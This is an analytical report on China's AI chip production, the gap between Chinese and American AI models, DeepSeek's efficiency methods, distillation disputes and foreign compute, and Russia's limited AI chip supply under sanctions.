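Epoch AI's estimate is the best available check on McGuire's forecast, though it compares Huawei with all the world's makers and McGuire compares it only with Nvidia. If Google's output of compute is about a third of Nvidia's, as McGuire estimated for 2025, Huawei's 3% of the world total is roughly 4% of Nvidia's output. That matches McGuire's forecast for 2026, although Epoch AI's estimate covers only one quarter.

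Market shares give a very different impression. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon would take 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23%, and foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34% to 21%. Xu said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the sales Huawei could count, but admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

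These are shares of a market that is short of chips. Morgan Stanley expects China's AI chip market to reach 646 billion yuan (about $90 billion) by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). In November 2026, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter, up 110% from a year earlier. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. It has no plans for a broad expansion abroad, because it can't meet demand at home.

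### Dies from Taiwan

Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers knows how many of its AI chips have been made entirely in China. TSMC made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024 despite the American ban, and Huawei obtained them through another Chinese company, Sophgo.

That stock of dies was large enough to supply every Ascend chip Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which use one die each. In 2025 it shipped 653,000 910Cs, which use two, and about 150,000 other chips. Together these needed about 2 million dies. SMIC was also making dies, and some of Huawei's chips surely used them, but the sales figures alone don't show that SMIC can make AI chips in volume.

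SemiAnalysis expected the Taiwanese dies to run out by about mid-2026. McGuire suspects that TSMC made the great majority of the dies in 910B and 910C chips, and that the 950 scores lower because it shows what SMIC can make on its own. The lower score is also consistent with the one-die explanation. Huawei's 2027 output will be better evidence because it should no longer include TSMC's dies.

SemiAnalysis believes that Taiwan's TSMC has also been making network switches and general-purpose processors for Huawei, on orders placed by shell companies. If so, SMIC has more capacity left for AI chips than it would if it had to make those parts too.

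### Is the bottleneck SMIC or memory?

A finished 910C needs two working dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so whichever part is scarcer sets the limit:

number of 910Cs = the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

SemiAnalysis argues that memory is scarcer. It estimates that China obtained 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced HBM controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025.

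China's main maker of working memory, CXMT, would then have to make up the shortfall. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

CXMT ships current-generation computer memory only a couple of years behind its Korean and American rivals, and SemiAnalysis expected it to have just under 15% of the world's capacity for such memory in 2026. HBM is harder to make because the maker has to create tiny vertical connections through each memory chip, stack the chips and bond them. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools but had not yet converted its production lines to HBM. Several Chinese packaging companies were also developing the stacking steps, so controls on CXMT alone would not stop the work.

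McGuire puts more weight on SMIC. He calculates that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Making them would take 11 million wafers if 30% of dies work and 75% of those survive packaging. SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even at the 2027 rate, that is less than 1 million wafers a year.

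McGuire and SemiAnalysis disagree less than they seem to, because McGuire asks what Huawei would need to equal Nvidia, while SemiAnalysis asks what stops Huawei from making a few million chips. At McGuire's yields, each wafer produces about 18 finished chips, so half of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 would let Huawei make about 6.5 million chips a year, if it had enough memory. In McGuire's much worse case, where 10% of dies work, half survive packaging and AI chips get a quarter of the capacity, Huawei could make only about 700,000. SMIC's yield is secret, so its true limit could be anywhere in this range.

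The evidence from 2026 slightly favours memory as the tighter limit. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. Xu said products such as memory and optical parts were in very short supply worldwide, and expected the shortage to end around 2029 globally and somewhat later in China.

Huawei has also started using memory of its own design. The 950PR has a cheaper type, and the 950DT has a faster one that can transfer 4 terabytes per second. Huawei has disclosed little about how it produces this memory. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that slower memory keeps both chips from matching the H200. Even so, Huawei's output does not seem to have collapsed in early 2026, as SemiAnalysis's forecast implied it would, though the company may still have been using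 up its foreign stocks.

### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. During training, each chip works on part of a model and must constantly exchange results with the others. Huawei says this communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a large cluster of ordinary servers.

Huawei's answer is the supernode, a group of cabinets whose chips can read each other's memory as if they belonged to one computer. The first large one linked 384 910C chips. Nvidia's comparable product links 72 chips in one cabinet at 1.8 terabytes per second each, but Xu says the speed drops to 0.2 terabytes per second between cabinets. Huawei's links carry up to 0.8 terabytes per second between cabinets. They also use one protocol throughout, which avoids the delay of converting data between protocols when it leaves a cabinet.

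Huawei claims that this lets a cluster of 100,000 chips achieve 35% of its theoretical performance in practice, up from 20% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). If Huawei's claim is right, each chip does 75% more useful work, and McGuire's method understates what Huawei gains from its networking.

Huawei has scaled back the planned size of its supernodes. In 2025 it promised one with 8,192 Ascend 950s by the end of 2026, but the one it exhibited in July had 1,024 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*). It also cut the Ascend 960 version from a planned 15,488 chips to 4,096. Customers can still connect many supernodes into a larger cluster, and Huawei says it is installing and testing one with 256,000 chips.

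The extra chips and links use a lot of electricity. Copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so larger systems need optical links, which turn electrical signals into light and back. The 960 supernode would have needed 48,000 ordinary optical modules, or almost twelve per chip. Huawei instead used 5,500 units placed a few centimetres from the processors, which it says saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip.

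A bigger drawback of older chip technology is that it uses more electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power consumption of Nvidia's chips doubled only about every 15 years, far more slowly than their performance. Together, these trends imply that performance per watt doubles roughly every 1.6 years. A chip three years behind would therefore use almost four times as much electricity for the same work.

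China can supply the power for this more easily than most countries. McGuire, who is otherwise sceptical of China's position, judges that it equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm, said that most Chinese data centres draw on the national grid, and that about 200,000 chips on one site is a fairly conservative number for the grid to support. Electricity also costs little compared with the hardware. A chip that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while AI chips cost thousands of dollars.

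Using more electricity can compensate for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. Even under McGuire's generous assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 of its 384-chip systems and about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027. Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its cabinets in the same period.

### The H200 episode

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best model Nvidia could previously sell there. Nvidia had told the government that Huawei could otherwise "satisfy global AI chip demand". McGuire warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

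Beijing then kept the chips out. Nvidia restarted production in March 2026 after Chinese companies placed orders, but in late April the US commerce secretary said Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026). *Global Times*, a party-aligned newspaper, blamed Nvidia for demanding non-refundable advance payment when American policy was so unpredictable.

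In July the Chinese government relented slightly and told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many it wanted and why. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by mid-August.

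The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter that began in late October assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

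Observers disagree about why Beijing held back. It may have been confident in Chinese chips. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, said in April that independent innovation would give China's AI the confidence to withstand containment. But Huawei says it can't meet demand, and a Shanghai export-control lawyer quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Beijing is more likely to have been confident in what Chinese makers will eventually produce than in what they can supply now.

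McGuire read Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. The US approval of the H200 a few months later fits that reading. The reading explains less well why Beijing then refused the H200 too, unless it was holding out for Blackwell.

Trivium China, a research firm, saw the policy as protecting Chinese chipmakers at the expense of the companies that build AI models. Chinese AI labs earn roughly a hundredth of what their American rivals earn, and a shortage of compute limits their growth. Trivium called the policy a huge mistake because it deprives the chipmakers' own customers of compute.

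A desire to protect domestic chipmakers best explains the July terms. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and the quota was small enough to leave the market to domestic suppliers. The compute of 200,000 H200s equals that of about 250,000 910Cs, or about 40% of Huawei's reported production target for the year if all its chips were 910Cs. That many H200s would help a few companies train large models without taking many orders from Huawei, which was already selling everything it could make.

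## Are China's leading AI models a product of its own technology?

China's leading AI models are only partly a product of its own technology. Chinese engineers design and train them, and have found ways to do so with far fewer chips than American companies use. But the developers of the strongest models still rely on American chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad, and some have probably trained their models on the outputs of American models. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to six months behind the best American ones overall.

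### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, treats models like students sitting an exam. It assumes that each model has a capability and each task a difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the results:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same capability. CAISI (2026) found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

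In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was only two months behind. CAISI also used non-public tests, which developers cannot train for, and V4 Pro did much worse on those. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

The next leading Chinese model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Part of the apparent improvement since April may come from a change in the tests, because CAISI's published results for GLM-5.2 do not include a test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro had done badly.

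Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model immediately entered the top tier of global AI. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it 57 points on an index that combines several tests, comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had come out 49 days before Kimi K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Other tests show a much larger gap.

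| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding, rated by human users | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office work with large sets of files | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Hardest level of FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | about 39% | up to almost 90% |
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated cyberattack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws it could exploit to run any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

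The coding and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The last two rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used only a few tests. K3 seems to be strongest where people judge a finished product and weakest on long, exact tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall and most likely six.

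A later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, gave a similar result in one field, cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Chinese models' lag has narrowed since late 2025, but it is not clearly smaller than in early 2025. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its R1 model matched a version of OpenAI's o1 from the previous month. That comparison probably overstated R1's ability, as DeepSeek's own tests later overstated V4 Pro's. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, calculates that Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with an average of seven.

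The gap also grew in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. An Alibaba model scored 145.3 that July, and leading Chinese models released between September and December scored no higher. Over the same months the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The Chinese developers then caught up again. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. That lag is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, though the leading open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese.

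K3 fit this pattern. Mowshowitz points out that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites 2.7%, from Stanford University. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. These figures depend heavily on which test is used. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 is 4 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public set of science questions that both models answer almost perfectly, and 36 points behind on a private programming test.

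A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in performance. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so a six-month lag means a roughly 2.8-fold difference in task length.

### How DeepSeek saves compute

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

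DeepSeek has explained its methods in unusual detail. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek says the final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days. It estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes earlier research and trial runs, so developing V3 cost more.

The first method, called mixture of experts, uses only a small part of the model at a time. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, the "experts", and a router that picks eight of them for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. One more expert handles every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. The compute needed for training is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens:

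6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A model of the same size that used every parameter would need eighteen times as much computation. The saving is smaller than that suggests, because such a model would perform better. DeepSeek's report on V2, the previous model, gives a fairer comparison. V2 outperformed an older DeepSeek model that used all of its 67 billion parameters, and cost 42.5% less to train on the same amount of text.

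The drawback is that all the experts must stay in memory, spread over many chips that constantly send each other data. Nvidia gave the H800 slower links than the chip it sold elsewhere, to comply with the export rules. DeepSeek therefore limited the traffic between servers by letting each token use experts on at most four of them.

The second method compresses the model's memory of a conversation. A model uses all the earlier tokens (words or parts of words) to produce the next one, and it stores a set of numbers for each to avoid recalculating them. An ordinary design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's "latent attention" stores a summary of 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs from that.

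At two bytes per number, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token across V3's 61 layers, instead of 4 megabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 7 gigabytes instead of 400, so it fits on one chip instead of several. V2, which introduced the method, needed 93% less of this memory than the older 67-billion-parameter model and could generate text up to 5.8 times as fast. The method is especially useful to companies that are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

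The third method is to calculate with less precise numbers. Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's calculations with 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so very small or very large quantities get lost. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and regularly moved running totals to a more precise format. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In its trials, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in a more precise run.

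Latent attention is mainly DeepSeek's own idea, but Google researchers had trained large mixture-of-experts models by 2017, and Nvidia had built 8-bit floating-point arithmetic into its chips before DeepSeek used it. Most of DeepSeek's work was therefore what China's 2006 science plan calls re-innovation. The 8-bit method would help much less on Huawei's 910C chip, which lacks native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

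These savings make the models cheaper to use, though less so for the most capable ones. CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts the average cost of a task in its tests at 4 cents for V4 Pro, 32 cents for GLM-5.2 and 94 cents for Kimi K3, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out a week before K3. On Artificial Analysis's test of office work, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took almost an hour per task.

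### Models trained on Chinese chips

A developer needs chips for three jobs, and a chip that does one well may fail at another. Pretraining teaches a model language and facts from trillions of words, and requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Inference, or running the finished model for users, is the easiest job because a small group of chips can answer each request separately.

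Memory explains part of the difference. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to store the parameter, its next adjustment and a record of past adjustments. Running a model can take as little as one byte per parameter. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so training all of them would take about 200 of Huawei's 910C chips just to store these values, while running the model at one byte per parameter takes about 13.

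Chinese chips were already used to run models for users, and they have now been used to post-train one. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions used at least 1,000 Huawei 910C chips to adjust all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek was not part of the team and had already pretrained the model. The project therefore shows that Huawei's chips can refine a very large model, but not that DeepSeek can create one on them.

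Other companies have gone further, according to *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), which relays a report by the party-aligned *Global Times*.

| Developer and model | Domestic hardware | Jobs done on it |
|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Xing 4.1 Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pretraining, post-training and running |
| Meituan, LongCat 2.0 | 50,000 accelerators | Training |
| ByteDance, Seed-OSS | Chinese chips, number not given | Pretraining |
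| Huawei and partners, DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training only |

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, released its 285-billion-parameter model in December 2026. The company used Huawei's MindSpore framework instead of an American one, and made training 15–30% faster by designing the model to suit the chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, finished training LongCat 2.0 in June.

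Clusters of this size are large enough to train some models but not others. The training times below assume that each 910C achieves 30% of its theoretical performance, which is between the 20% and 35% that Huawei has given for large clusters. They are based on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train three well-known models.

| Model | Estimated operations | On 8,192 910Cs | On 50,000 910Cs |
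|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 13 months | 2 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 years | 16 months |

A cluster like China Telecom's could comfortably train a model such as V3, and one like Meituan's could probably match the compute used to train a leading American model from 2025. The second comparison is uncertain because Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and Meituan's accelerators may be faster or slower than the 910C. Both comparisons cover only the final training run, and developers use many more chips to try out ideas first.

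Training on Chinese chips does not seem to have ended the compute shortage. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, called lack of compute the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model, according to 정. Yan gave M4 only 50 points out of 100, even though MiniMax had redesigned everything from the model to the hardware to save compute.

Software is becoming less of an obstacle. FlagOS, a system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, lets developers run the same model on 35 types of chip from 21 manufacturers. This makes it easier to leave Nvidia's CUDA, although a model may still run poorly on some of those chips.

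### Nvidia chips at home and abroad

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek's best-known models, V3 and R1, relied on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia could legally sell this chip in China until late 2023. Because chips last for years, those bought before the controls can support several generations of models. Chinese companies later bought the weaker H20 in large numbers.

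The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 chips had reached China in breach of the controls in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The middle figure is large compared with Huawei's sales of AI chips that year, which MERICS put at 200,000, and many of the illegal chips were probably faster than Huawei's. But the range is too wide to tell how much they contributed to any particular model.

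Until the November 2026 rule on remote access, Chinese companies could also freely rent Nvidia chips abroad that were newer than the ones they could buy. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute.

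Moonshot's expectation gives a rough idea of how much it depends on compute abroad. If its release interval depends entirely on compute, a doubling implies that half of its compute is abroad. If some of the six months goes on work that needs few chips, the share must be higher, because the rest of the work would have to slow down by more than half. Both calculations assume that Moonshot would keep its models the same size and could not find enough domestic chips. Moonshot may find ways around the loss, but its expectation suggests that one of China's two strongest developers does at least half its computing outside the country.

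A longer interval between releases would also increase the average lag. If each Moonshot model is six months behind on the day it comes out, and a new one comes out every six months, Moonshot is between six and twelve months behind at any time, or nine on average. With a new model every year, the average rises to twelve. The average lag for China as a whole would grow less, as long as other developers released models in between.

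Z.ai faces a similar problem. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but The Business Times reports that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, matches models three or four times its size. If that is right, better design has made up for some of the missing compute.

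### Open research and distillation

Chinese developers also use research and software that American companies publish. Jin and colleagues found that these developers had widely adopted American open-weight models. Chinese companies now also release models that others build on. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family and argues that this open system helps Chinese companies work near the frontier despite limited compute.

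A more contentious practice is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models this way to build competing ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

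DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had trained V3, the base model for R1, on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained text generated by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not added any deliberately. This reply covers R1 and V3, not the later models or Anthropic's accusation.

The amount of data involved suggests that distillation helps mainly in post-training. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it could be a rich set of worked examples for teaching a model to write code or use tools. This fits Mowshowitz's judgment that K3 was "somewhat distilled" and closer to the American models in post-training than in pretraining.

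The delay of GLM-5.5 is better evidence. The Business Times, again citing an unnamed source, reports that the model was delayed partly by American companies' safeguards against distillation. If so, its developer had a use for American outputs, since losing access to them would not otherwise have slowed it down.

If the United States is considering slowing down, China's dependence on American inputs matters more than how many months behind it is. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a part built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. If American companies paused, the American-derived part would stop improving, and Chinese progress would slow. Nobody has measured the size of each part, but the reported delays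 at Moonshot and Z.ai suggest that the American-derived part is substantial.

### Who paid for the models

Private money paid for most of China's leading models. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that financed its research. Moonshot raised money from investors including Alibaba, and ByteDance and Meituan pay for their models from their own businesses. Z.ai has closer links with the state, since researchers from Tsinghua University founded it and several city governments have invested in it. But it also sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI reports that its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so investors are paying for expected growth.

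The models are therefore weak evidence for the kind of state programme that built China's bombs and satellites. No government committee set DeepSeek a target or chose its methods. The state helped indirectly by paying for the universities that trained the engineers and by promoting open-source software in its five-year plans. It has also hindered the companies by limiting how many H200s they could buy.

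State money matters much more in the chips. Public funds supported SMIC and its suppliers, and China Telecom and Meituan could not have trained their models in China without domestic accelerators. Xing 4.1 Preview comes closest to being entirely a state product, with a state-owned developer, Huawei's chips and a Chinese framework. It has 285 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Kimi K3. Kimi K3's developer expects each new model to take twice as long without foreign compute.

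## How far can Russia get in AI under sanctions?

Russia can train large language models that trail the best American ones by roughly a year, but it almost certainly trains them on Nvidia chips that sanctions forbid it to buy. It cannot make a useful AI chip itself. Its factories mass-produce chips of a generation Intel introduced more than twenty years ago, and the country looks unable to meet its official dates for catching up. Its best hope of a regular supply is now China, but Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

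### What Russian factories can make

Mikron, in Zelenograd, runs Russia's most advanced volume chip production, at 90 nm. It bought the process from Europe's STMicroelectronics and opened the line in 2012, when Intel was already selling 22 nm chips. Mikron later developed a 65 nm process, but most of its output has stayed at 90 nm and above.

These chips are good enough for bank cards, travel passes and many industrial controls, but not for AI. Intel's first 90 nm processors had about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre, a hundredth of the density of SMIC's N+3 process. At Intel's density, the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 would cover more than two of Mikron's 200 mm wafers.

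Mikron prints its chips on foreign machines. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center and Planar, a Belarusian company, have built a Russian alternative that prints 350 nm features, a size Intel was using in 1995.

| Official target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic 350 nm lithography machine | 2024 | Developer announced completion in March 2025 |
| Domestic 130 nm lithography machine | 2026 | Still in development in 2025 |
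| 28 nm chips | 2030, then brought forward to 2027 | No Russian factory makes them |
| 14 nm chips | 2030 | No Russian factory makes them |

In 2023 the government brought forward its target date for making 28 nm chips, although it had no machines to make them. *Russia's AI industry fuels the war*, a study by Kontur, a Ukrainian think tank that wants tighter sanctions, emphasises that Russia has no access to EUV lithography. A more basic problem is that Russia also lacks the older immersion DUV machines that SMIC uses to make its best chips. China's Aishengna could in principle supply some, but it makes only a few and Chinese chipmakers want them.

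A physics institute in Nizhny Novgorod has proposed skipping ahead to a machine that uses 11.2 nm light instead of the 13.5 nm light in ASML's machines. By the standard formula, that would print features 17% smaller with the same optics. In 2025 the institute presented a roadmap with a first machine for 40 nm chips by 2028 and one for chips below 10 nm by 2036. This would be original innovation in the Chinese sense, but Russia would have to develop its own mirrors and coatings for a wavelength that no chip factory uses.

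### Elbrus and Baikal

Russia has capable chip designers. The Moscow company MCST designed the Elbrus processors, and Baikal Electronics designed the Baikal series. Both lines are for servers and office computers rather than AI. TSMC made the most advanced of these chips, at 28 and 16 nm, but stopped supplying Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

MCST announced in 2022 that it would move production to Mikron. Mikron's 90 nm line cannot make MCST's 16 nm designs, so MCST would have to go back to simpler and slower processors. Baikal Electronics still had some finished bare chips and tried to have them packaged in Russia, which involves mounting each chip on a base with electrical contacts. In 2024, more than half of these processors were reportedly defective.

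Huawei also lost access to TSMC, but it could take its designs to SMIC, which was only a few years behind. Russian designers had no comparable factory at home. Sanctions were not the only obstacle. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, tested an Elbrus server in 2021, before TSMC stopped production, and rejected it because it had too few cores and slow memory.

### Russia's supply of AI chips

Sber, the technology group that Sberbank has become, is Russia's leading AI developer. An expert close to its AI team said it had gathered about 9,000 graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, since February 2022. Dobrynin could not confirm the number (*As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, 2025). Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 of these processors in 2024 alone, and China's Meituan used 50,000 accelerators to train one model.

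Russia's best-known AI supercomputers predate the main sanctions. *消失的大国* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, lists three at the internet company Yandex and two at Sber, which mostly use Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips. The fastest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since dropped out of the top 100.

Sber has used newer chips too. According to its model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, a language model from July 2026, was trained entirely with 8-bit floating-point numbers. The A100 and V100 have no hardware for this format, and Nvidia had stopped supplying Russia before it released its first chips that do. So Sber either imported restricted chips or rented them abroad.

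Russia usually gets restricted chips through what Russians call grey imports, in which front companies buy them in third countries. Kontur estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips from more than 6,000 companies have reached Russia since 2022, and that sanctioned electronics cost twice as much as before the war. Dobrynin says Nvidia does not honour warranties on such chips when they burn out.

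Grey imports have kept Russia supplied, but on a small scale. Russian customers spent 62.7 billion roubles, or about $750 million, on AI accelerators in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*. That is less than a seventh of the $5.6 billion that ByteDance committed to a single Huawei chip. Nvidia cards made up about 84% of the units. The most popular card was the RTX 4060, a gaming card with too little memory for any large model.

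KCSI, an intelligence research centre at King's College London, puts China's domestic production at 13 times Russia's and America's at 33 times Russia's. It does not define the measure, but it cannot have counted AI chips. The two ratios imply that the United States makes only two and a half times as much as China, whereas Nvidia alone produces about 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

### What the state has promised and funded

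Russia revised its 2019 national AI strategy in February 2024. It promised at least 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and an increase in supercomputing power from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second).

Russia's national goal of one exaflop by 2030 is less ambitious than it sounds. The 2022 figure matches the combined score of the seven Russian machines then in the TOP500 ranking. On the same test, Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops in 2023 with 14,400 H100s, so one exaflop corresponds to about 26,000 of those chips, half as many accelerators as Meituan used.

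Russia's public funding is also modest. The government budgeted about 25 billion roubles for its first federal AI project between 2021 and 2024, roughly $330 million at the time. In 2024 it announced a programme of more than 240 billion roubles, about $2.5 billion, to replace foreign chipmaking equipment by 2030. Public funding for China's chip industry is an estimated $150 billion. HSMC, the Wuhan foundry that closed without making a chip, had alone planned to spend seven times as much as the Russian equipment programme.

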